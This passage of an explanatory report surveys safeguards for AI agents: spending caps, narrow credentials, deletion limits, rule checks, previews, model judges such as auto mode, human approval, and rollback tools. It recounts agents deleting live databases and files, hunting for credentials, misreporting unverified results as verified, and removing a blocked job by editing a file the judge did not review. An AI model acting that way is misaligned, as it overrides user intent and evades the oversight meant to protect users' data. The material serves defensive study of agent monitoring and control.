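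Ye and Tan also tested contracts on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate was 52.9%, compared with 60.0% without one. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop, and the enforced cap described in the previous section lowered agents' success rate by 20 percentage points.

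The 50,000-token cap probably contributed little to the savings, because it was far above what the agents under contract normally used. The savings more likely came from limiting the agents to three rounds instead of six and sending them messages about their remaining budget.

### Provider caps and late alerts

Model and cloud providers offer limits that run on their own computers, where a bug in the user's harness can't disable them. Some of these are true caps, which stop new work, and others only send a message. They also differ in how quickly they act:

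- Anthropic's session budgets check the total before each model request.
- OpenAI offers both an alert and a hard limit, and OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that the hard limit does not take effect instantly.
- Google's caps on its Gemini models lag by about ten minutes, according to Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.
- AWS Budgets, Amazon's tool for cloud accounts, relies on billing data that can be 24 hours old, as InfoQ explains in its article on the DN42 bill.

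| Control | At the limit | Possible excess |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic session budget | The session pauses | One model request per thread |
| OpenAI hard limit | Requests fail | A small amount |
| OpenAI spend alert | The user gets a message | No limit |
| Google project cap | The cap takes effect late | About ten minutes of spending |
| AWS Budgets | An alert or a preset action follows | Up to a day of spending or more |

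When a session exceeds its Anthropic budget, the excess is usually small. In the company's example, a session capped at 50 cents may stop at 53. But each thread can finish one request after the cap is reached, so 20 sub-agents each finishing a 10-cent request could together exceed the cap by $2.

Google's spend cap for the Gemini API can take effect ten minutes late, and Google makes users pay for the excess. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, the delay would add about $100.

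A budget alert that arrives a day late can be useless. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose Amazon bill, normally $10 to $15 a month, reached $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys. A runaway agent can also spend quickly, as the DN42 bill showed.

Alerts on actions can come much sooner than alerts on spending. Amazon logs the launch of a server within minutes, but its cost can take up to a day to appear in the billing data. InfoQ recommends alerts on such launches. These could have revealed the DN42 agent's duplicate servers while it was still creating them, though a person or program would still have had to respond.

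Users also need to know what period a cap covers. Anthropic lets developers set a budget for an agent that starts automatically, but the budget applies to each session separately. An agent that starts every hour with a $20 budget could therefore spend $480 a day without exceeding its cap.

A spending limit may only send a notification instead of blocking requests. In May 2024, Willison quoted OpenAI's statement that requests beyond a project's monthly limit "will be rejected". A user later reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support staff had confirmed these limits now only triggered notifications. OpenAI's current documentation again describes a hard limit, which users have to switch on. A developer can check whether a limit blocks requests by setting a very low one on a test project and seeing if they fail.

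### Narrow credentials and deletion protection

A spending cap offers little protection against deletions, because deleting data usually costs almost nothing. Limits on actions are more useful, and the simplest is to give the agent a credential that doesn't allow the harmful action. An agent investigating a fault may only need to read files and logs. With a read-only credential, it can't delete them even if it mistakes live data for a test copy. At PocketOS, by contrast, a credential created for managing web domains could also delete the live database.

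InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, with credentials that expire quickly and rules that block expensive types of server. A rule blocking expensive servers would have stopped the DN42 agent from launching servers with 48 processors, whatever it had concluded about the job. The agent could still have launched many small servers, so a limit on the number of servers would also help.

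Narrow credentials are harder to design when the task requires the dangerous permission. Alexey Grigorev's agent had to delete duplicate servers, so a ban on deletion would have made the task impossible. A better credential would have allowed the agent to delete only the duplicates, but someone would first have had to identify them correctly, which was the step that went wrong.

Deletion protection covers individual objects. Amazon's database service, for example, refuses to delete a database while this setting is on. The setting would have stopped `terraform destroy` from removing Grigorev's database, though not the servers around it. The refusal would also have given the agent evidence that the database was not a disposable duplicate.

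This setting doesn't prevent an agent from emptying the tables inside a database, and an agent with broad enough permissions can switch it off. An agent might do this if it treats the refusal as just another error to fix. The permission to change the setting should therefore belong to a credential the agent doesn't have.

### A maximum number of deletions

Software between the agent and its tools can also count actions and block any beyond a set number. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against rules before allowing it. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can now depend on what the agent has already done in the same session.

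One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks a fourth money transfer within five minutes. Another makes each approval valid for a single transfer. A limit like the first could block an agent's eleventh deletion. In the folder story, where the agent deleted forty files after losing the instruction to wait, that limit would have saved thirty of them.

The right limit on deletions depends on the task. An agent asked to remove 500 duplicates would soon reach a limit of ten, but the user could check those ten deletions and then raise the limit. The limit works best when it is close to the number of deletions the task should need, because an attempt to delete many more is then a sign that something has gone wrong.

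A deletion limit can fail if it counts tool calls, because one call can run a script that deletes many files. A gateway that counts calls would have missed nearly all the deletions by the script that followed the Windows junctions, as would a log of tool calls. Counting calls is reliable only if each call deletes one named object and the agent has no other way to delete, such as a command line. Even then, a single deletion within the limit could remove an entire database.

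AWS's counts also restart with each new session, and the program sending the requests chooses the session's identifier. AWS therefore warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The limit could also fail by accident if a harness restarts after a crash and opens a new session. Storing the identifier outside the agent, with the rest of the run's record, would let the harness reuse it and continue the count.

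### Step limits, time limits and stop switches

Step and time limits are easy to set. Ye and Tan found both in all eight of the widely used agent frameworks they surveyed. These limits work well against loops, even when each step costs little, but they are too slow to prevent most deletions. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the Windows script finished in under two minutes.

A time limit may also fail to stop an agent on time. Ye and Tan's software checks the elapsed time before each action, so a command that is already running can continue past the deadline. Stopping it requires a separate time limit on the command itself.

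Rate limits control how fast an agent works. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes limits on requests, tokens and how long an agent keeps connections open. AWS offers all three because different failures use different resources. A retry loop makes many requests, while long reasoning may use many tokens in only a few requests. A rate limit slows a loop but doesn't end it, so an agent restricted to ten calls a minute can still make 4,800 in eight hours.

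A person who notices a problem needs to be able to stop the agent without relying on the model. Summer Yue's messages to her OpenClaw agent had no effect, and she had to kill its processes by hand. A proper stop switch would kill the processes remotely and revoke the agent's credentials, so that scripts it had already started could not send new requests to outside services. Servers the agent had rented would keep running, and costing money, until somebody shut them down separately.

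### After the cap stops the agent

A cap limits the loss but doesn't correct the agent's record. If the agent was stuck in a loop, raising the cap lets it continue from the same history and may well lead it to repeat the same step. Anthropic's sessions resume automatically when a user raises the budget, so any correction has to be made before the increase.

A cap can also stop an agent before it has written anything. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates Anthropic's cap with an agent that researches a market and writes a report. With a cap of 10 cents, the session stopped at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written any of the report. After Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the agent continued from the same point and finished for $1.83.

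That worked because an interrupted web search does no harm and the platform had kept the agent's history and files. An agent moving customers to a new billing system could stop after creating the new accounts but before closing the old ones. If the pause lasts until the next billing date, both systems may charge the same people.

A harness can make this less likely by reserving some money for finishing or reversing a half-completed change. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of a shared budget for coordination and unexpected costs, and a reserve for safe stopping could work the same way. The harness would stop new work when only the reserve was left, then use it to bring the two systems back into agreement. If the agent's record is wrong, though, the agent may spend the reserve finishing the wrong change, so the harness or a person should first compare the record with the actual accounts.

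## Checks on an action before it runs

A hard cap limits how much an agent can delete or spend, but it doesn't distinguish good deletions from bad ones. A verifier can sometimes do so by comparing a proposed action with some evidence before the harness carries it out. The verifier can be a program, a second model or a person. Its value depends largely on the evidence it uses, because a verifier that relies on the agent's own record is likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

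### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also studied 95 failed runs to find where each error began and what could have caught it. In nearly all of the runs, a team of agents was trying to answer a question, usually using web searches or code. Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field record according to a written protocol. The record covered the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and the safeguards that could have caught it.

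In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the wrong answer or stall came after a further 67% of the run. In 40 runs the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information, which is not state loss in itself. In 25 it invented a fact or result, and in 10 it misread or dropped something in its input.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did nothing with it, usually without mentioning it. In 19 runs, the agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

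Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs (31%). Agents retried, made a new plan or otherwise responded in 34 runs, but only four responses removed any of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so they repeated the same loop in a different form.

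Claude also judged which safeguards could have observed and reached each error. A run could count for several.

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A separate model that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A task contract, which fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 67% |
| Rereading the environment before acting on a belief | 43% |
| A rule that ends a stalled run | 40% |
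| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Fixed rules on each action | 32% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |

The task contract ranks high partly because, in 10 runs, a managing agent began by giving its team a garbled or substituted task, so the team never saw the real question. Comparing the team's task with the original request would have revealed this. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

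These percentages are upper limits on what the safeguards could do, because Wang and colleagues did not test any of them. They also studied only failures, so they could not count false alarms. These could be common, because Zhao and colleagues found error signals about as often in successful coding runs as in failed ones. No person checked a sample of the records, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of these the starting point Claude picked was within one step of that mistake.

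The study also provides little evidence about destructive actions, because the tasks were question answering and programming in isolated environments, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The agents did not cause all of the failures. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source collection, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

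### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is the simplest verifier. It reads the command or tool call and applies the same test every time. A rule that keeps deletions inside a workspace, meaning the folder the agent is supposed to work in, needs four steps:

1. Replace shorthand such as `~` with the folder it stands for.
2. Turn the result into a full path, starting from the top of the disk.
3. Follow any links to find where the path really leads.
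4. Refuse the deletion unless the final location is inside the workspace.

This rule would have stopped `rm -rf ~`, since the home folder is not inside the workspace. A rule that only searched the command for the word "home" would have missed it. Step 3 deals with links like the Windows junctions. But in that case a script deleted the files, so the rule would have had to check each deletion as the operating system carried it out, not only the command that started the script.

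The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an "accept edits" mode in which Claude Code can run a fixed set of commands, including `rm`, `mv` and `cp`, inside the working directory without asking. This is convenient for editing code, but it also lets through harmful deletions in that directory, and it would not protect files that overwrite one another there, as Anuraag Gupta's did.

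Rules can also miss many harmful runs or raise many false alarms. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written rules on recorded runs of agents executing Python code. The rules missed 1 of 38 harmful runs but raised 31 false alarms. On simulated household robots, another set of expert-written rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 harmful runs.

The AutoSpec software revises such rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Suppose a rule blocks every command that deletes files. If this stops harmless clean-ups of temporary files, AutoSpec can add an exception for them. If the rule then misses folders deleted through a particular Python function, AutoSpec can add that function as a second condition. For code, the revised rules missed no harmful runs and raised 2 false alarms. For the robots, they missed 3 harmful runs and raised 4 false alarms.

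Those results are probably optimistic. Ma and colleagues say they tested the revised rules on runs not used to revise them, but the robot dataset contains only 52 harmful runs and the results cover all 52. The code runs averaged 1.4 events each. A model wrote the safe code runs, with instructions to avoid the conditions that the rules look for.

An exception for temporary files also has to define "temporary". The harness's log of files created during the task is a safer basis for this than the agent's description, because the agent may be mistaken.

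Software can block an action that an agent's written instructions only forbid. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the two approaches with four coding agents. A software gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from OpenCode, which was denied seven times in one step. With no gate and a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Most agents therefore stayed within the boundaries without being blocked, so a gate can go unused for a long time before it is needed.

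### Previews

A preview shows what an action would change. For example, Terraform's `plan` command can list what a deletion would remove. Running it just before `terraform destroy` would have shown the live course platform on that list, but Alexey Grigorev or the agent would still have had to read the list and recognise what was on it.

Many commands offer no preview, and their text may reveal little about what they will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever clean-up steps a project's Makefile contains. In one project it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A verifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

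Their system, Caper, makes its own preview by running the command for real in a place where it can reverse the result:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records file changes, reads of passwords and similar secrets, and attempted connections.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under a kilobyte, and gives it to a second model along with the conversation.
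4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. This is a good test for state loss because the harm comes from not knowing what the command will do in the current environment. The table shows the results by what the second model received.

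| What the second model read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a predicted effect | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effect | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a preview, the model prevented harm mainly by treating every action as suspect. A prediction of the action's effects reduced harm further, but the model still treated harmless counterparts as just as suspect. It could distinguish them from the harmful actions only when given the observed effects. In one task, the command `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

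The preview still needs a capable model to judge it. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model, adding the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A model that read only the command and the observed effects let through less harm (1.0%) than one that also read the conversation. This result may be specific to these tasks, where the user never wanted the harmful change. When the user has asked for a deletion, the verifier needs to see the request to check whether the listed files are the right ones.

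In a broader set of 682 coding tasks, whose risks ranged from deleted data to leaked passwords, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 19.7% without any check. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

Caper can preview only what happens inside its container. At PocketOS, the harmful action was a request to an outside hosting company. With the network off, the preview would have shown an attempted connection but not that the volume held the live database. Letting the request through would have deleted the database. For remote services, the provider has to offer the preview. A tool can also behave differently on a second run, but Caper avoids this for approved commands by keeping the result of the first run.

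### A fresh reading of the environment

The environment may change between a preview or an approval and the action itself. A harness can reduce this risk by rereading the target just before the action runs. In the clinic-booking experiment described earlier, displaying the appointment's current location removed nearly all of Claude Opus 5's errors.

A check has to cover the fact that makes the action safe. Checking that a folder exists doesn't show whether it contains links to somewhere else, and checking that a database is running doesn't show whether customers use it. Claude Code has a well-chosen check for commands like `git reset --hard`, which can discard edits that a developer has not yet committed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model that reviews such commands first receives the repository's current status, which lists those edits.

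Even a reading taken a second earlier can be out of date. Wang and colleagues point out that a check goes stale unless it is tied to the version it examined. Many storage services allow a check to be tied to a version. In the folder example from the first section, a colleague signs one copy of a lease after the agent has compared it with another. Suppose the signature changes that copy from version 7 to version 8. The harness would send the request "delete this file if it is still at version 7", and the service would refuse it. The service checks the version and deletes the file in a single step, so the file can't change in between.

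The condition on an action has to include everything the decision depends on. For example, an agent might ask a service to delete a duplicate file only if that file is still at version 7. The deletion is safe only while the other copy exists, which the condition doesn't check. If a colleague has moved the other copy to the bin, the duplicate is still at version 7 and the service deletes it.

Some readings are also out of date. In Li's simulated mail service, for example, a search could miss a message that had already been sent.

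### A second model as judge

Rules and version checks can't determine whether "clean up my old branches" includes branches on a shared server, but a second model can try to. The best-documented example in wide use is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

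According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search can run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, goes to the judge.

The judge works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If an action is flagged, the judge then reasons about the same input more carefully, which cut that rate to 0.4%.

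The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't bias the judge toward approval, and the output because it may contain planted instructions. This makes the judge more independent but less able to check facts. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the judge can't tell whether the ID came from a real listing or the agent made it up.

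A judge that reads the user's original messages could catch an agent that has lost an instruction in compaction, as long as the harness gives the judge those messages and not the summary. A false belief about the environment is harder to catch when the evidence against it is in tool output that the judge doesn't see. But an agent with a false belief often also does something suspicious. At PocketOS, the agent searched an unrelated file for a credential, and auto mode's rules forbid searching for credentials, whatever the agent believes about the volume.

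### Published error rates

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the complete system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also collected 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. The judge let 17% of these through, though the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

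In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent had to cancel old jobs, restart services, or delete stale files or branches, while similar items nearby belonged to other people or the live system. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%).

Auto mode let unsafe actions through partly because it did not review file edits. In one run, it blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job. In another, the agent removed the same job by editing a file that listed the jobs. All 51 unsafe edits of this kind went through. Auto mode's judge also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70%).

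Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between 17% and 81%. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and stored the list of jobs inside the project folder. They don't regard their figure as contradicting Anthropic's. Their test is closer to the real clean-ups that went wrong, where the agent was allowed to delete something and chose the wrong thing. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the judge.

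Checking actions one at a time can also miss violations that come from a combination of steps. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the customer's data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested several monitors on 72 simulated runs, 38 of which ended in a violation, mostly of this kind. A model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs. Giving it the last three actions increased both figures, to 57.9% and 47.1%.

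Their own monitor, which tracks the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool used so far, caught 94.7% of violations with 11.8% false alarms. But it is also given the type of task, which may explain the whole result. In the full set of 357 runs, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of other tasks. A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% with 12% false alarms.

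The table lists the main results. For Caper and the auto mode that Wu and colleagues ran, it gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm.

| Check | What it faced | Harm missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Real oversteps and ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | Ambiguous clean-ups and restarts | 81% | 20% |
| Auto mode with another company's model (Wu and colleagues) | Harm hidden in a tool | 63% | 4% |
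| Caper (Wu and colleagues) | Harm hidden in a tool | 8% | 1% |
| Expert rules (Ma and colleagues) | Python code | 3% | 31 runs |
| Model shown ten labelled examples (Ma and colleagues) | Python code | 32% | 0 runs |
| Keyword rules (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | Mostly data leaks | 55% | 56% |
| Model judging single steps (Dhodapkar and Pishori) | Mostly data leaks | 47% | 38% |

The three miss rates reported for auto mode range from 17% to 81%, so a miss rate is of little use without a description of the test. To know how well a judge would protect its servers, a team has to try the judge on the team's own kind of task.

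False alarms add up over a long task. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions can expect two blocks. Auto mode makes these blocks tolerable by giving the agent the reason for each one and letting it try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to a person. At a rate of 20%, the same agent would reach the 20-block limit after about 100 actions.

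### Human approval and fatigue

A person can know things that no log contains, such as which database the customers use. But approval prompts usually show only the command, and they appear often. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

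In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is already very low, so session length can't explain most of the misses. The testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or may not have understood the commands. They were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers guarding their own database would probably do better, though how much better can't be determined from the study. Anthropic sells the product that won the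 comparison and did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study.

Using both checks would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or 5%. Wang and colleagues give the general formula. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second check miss a harmful action, then

> P(both miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

Here that is 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. The second factor is the one to measure, because a check that does well overall may still miss the same cases as its partner, most likely when both rely on the same evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the group relied on a source that several models shared. Requiring agreement between independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the models' votes blocked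 7.4% and was equally safe.

Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A safeguard that interrupts users constantly can therefore protect them less than one that rarely interrupts.

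Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

People are more critical when they are asked to approve more at once, less often. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also state what the agent intends to do, which is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

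Asking for approval less often won't help if the person has no better information than the agent, as in Grigorev's case. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not have revealed them. An approval prompt should therefore show an action's effects as well as its text. The developer who lost files through the Windows junctions would have had little reason to refuse a prompt to run a script that refreshes the mirror, but would have found it much harder to approve a prompt listing 48,218 files in the live project.

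## Snapshots, backups and undo

No check catches every harmful action, so how long the damage lasts depends on what people can restore afterwards. An agent's mistake can affect the agent's memory (the history in its input), the files and running programs on the machine where it works, and data on remote services.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always restore the agent's memory, because the memory is text that it can cut off at an earlier point. It can restore files only if somebody saved a copy, and restoring remote data may require an undo function that the service doesn't offer. The tokens and time the agent has used can't be recovered.

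### Restoring one without the others

Restoring only one of the three can itself cause state loss. Suppose Alexey Grigorev had rolled his laptop back to just before the agent ran `terraform destroy`. The state file would again have listed the course platform, which Amazon had already deleted, and an agent relying on it would have assumed the platform was still running. Restoring only the agent's history can make it repeat a payment, as in the example of the transfer to Bob.

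*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of partial restoration. Its software saves the agent's history and working folder before each decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes notes on what went wrong. The software then restores the history and files from that point and adds the notes to the agent's input. GPT-5.4 attempted 82 long engineering tasks, and after each submission a program showed the model the first requirement it had failed.

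| What the software restored | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent carried on) | 62.2% |
| History and files, with notes | 87.8% |
| History only, with notes | 43.9% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| History and files, without notes | 51.2% |

Restoring the history without the files was worse than restoring nothing. The agent's input then described the folder as it had been before the mistake, but the later changes were still on disk. The agent solved about three more tasks with only the files restored than with nothing restored, but the difference could be chance. Without notes, the agent had no record of why its first attempt had failed and could easily repeat it.

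In one task, an agent repairing an astronomy library had to leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Starting from scratch recovered the files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts completed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step just before the overwriting, kept its repairs and finished the task.

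AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a change to a remote database.

### Planarian's statepoints

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues described in September 2026, also covers some remote data. It saves statepoints, each a combined snapshot of the files, running programs and remote data at one moment. The agent's commands run in an isolated container, and its calls to remote services pass through a proxy, a program that can record and modify them.

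Planarian saves a statepoint as follows:

1. It waits for current commands and remote calls to finish, and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the programs in the container and saves their memory and files, normally copying only what has changed since the last statepoint.
3. It notes the current position in the proxy's log of remote calls.
4. It accepts the statepoint only if every part was successful, then lets the programs continue.

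Without the pause, a statepoint could combine files from before a database update with a log position from after it.

Planarian's proxy prepares to undo each change as the agent makes it, so the remote service doesn't need to save copies of its data. If the agent asks to delete 30 customer records, the proxy saves those rows, deletes them, and records which rows were affected. The database treats these steps as one transaction, so either all of them happen or none do. The proxy rejects any request it can't undo.

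To return to a statepoint, Planarian works in this order:

1. It stops the container.
2. It undoes the remote changes, latest first, back to the noted position in the log.
3. It restores the files and then the running programs.
4. It gives the harness a notice for the agent's input, which describes the restored state and what happened when earlier attempts continued from it.

Unlike AgentRewind, Planarian leaves the agent's history in place. The agent can still learn from its failed attempts, but its input also describes effects that no longer exist. It has to work out from the notice which statements are out of date. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses this by keeping reusable lessons and restoring everything else to the checkpoint. In the AgentRewind experiment, leaving the old history in place lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points. Planarian may have a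 similar problem, although nobody has compared the two systems directly.

The time cost is low, largely because Planarian can save a statepoint while the model is composing its next step.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not reported |

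Guo and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded actions, so the figures measure speed, not whether an agent or user would notice a mistake and choose the right statepoint. Agents chose their own statepoints in three games, and scores rose 15-fold in Mario and 1.4-fold in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. But a player's death in a game is obvious, whereas a user may not notice a missing folder for weeks.

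Coverage is a bigger limitation than speed. The remote undo works only for SQL databases so far, and only for calls that go through the proxy. Shell commands that contact a service directly, such as `terraform destroy`, bypass the proxy. Even this partial coverage is unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it found and that undo for outside effects is rarer still.

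A restore also doesn't help if the mistake was already in the plan, as it was in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Undo can erase later work

Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the agent's remote data in the meantime. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address on Monday and the customer adds a new phone number on Tuesday. Restoring the row saved on Monday would correct the address but delete the phone number.

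Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, produced the same kind of loss with files. An agent edited a text file, and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's in all four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to decide in the four where they were on the same line.

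A database can use a conditional undo. For example, it can restore an old address only if the current one is still the one the agent wrote. In both of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of undo kept the later value when someone had changed the same row after the agent. These are small, constructed cases, but they show why undo gets riskier the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

### AIR: detection and repair inside the loop

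*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) adds incident response to an agent's loop, so the agent checks for harm after it acts. Each of its rules names a tool that triggers a check, describes a kind of harm in plain language, and gives instructions for repair. For example, one rule for a household robot applies whenever the robot pours something. If liquid has landed on an electrical appliance, the robot switches the appliance off (containment) and cleans up the spill (recovery). AIR then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

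Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on tasks designed to cause harm. They report success rates above 90% for detection, repair and prevention. The table adds up their results by type of agent.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 counted as repairable |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 |

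The coding agent's perfect repair score excludes most of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 risk categories because the harm was irreversible. In one of these categories, the deletion of sensitive files, AIR detected all eight incidents but could not restore the files. When a model wrote the rules instead of a person, some of its repair instructions were ones the agent couldn't carry out, such as "restore deleted file". AIR would need a snapshot or backup for that instruction to work.

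Detection rates would probably be lower for state loss. The researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of each risk, but nobody involved expected most of the deletions described earlier. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless robot and browser tasks, but its checks made harmless tasks take 40–44% longer.

Planning the repair in advance helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed the repair instructions and let the agents improvise, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent.

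### Compensation and its limits

Compensation means taking a new action to offset an earlier one, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s as the "saga", a long job split into steps, each with a matching undo action.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call an agent makes. If a job fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software goes through the log in reverse. For each booking, it finds the matching cancellation tool and cancels using the confirmation number from the original reply.

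In a harder test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. The software left no stray bookings in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but failed all three with GPT-5.4. Ordinary agents failed every run with either model. In these runs, a model had to work out which tool undid which, although developers can specify the pairs themselves.

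If the software finds no matching undo action, it treats the original action as having had no lasting effect. This is risky for an email, because the rollback could look complete while the message is still in the recipient's inbox.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes before an agent runs them. The examples here are illustrations.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a file |
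| R1 | Exact restoration is possible | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2 | A further action offsets it at a known cost | Booking a flight with a $30 cancellation fee |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Removing a colleague's access |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse or offset it | Emailing a customer list to a stranger |

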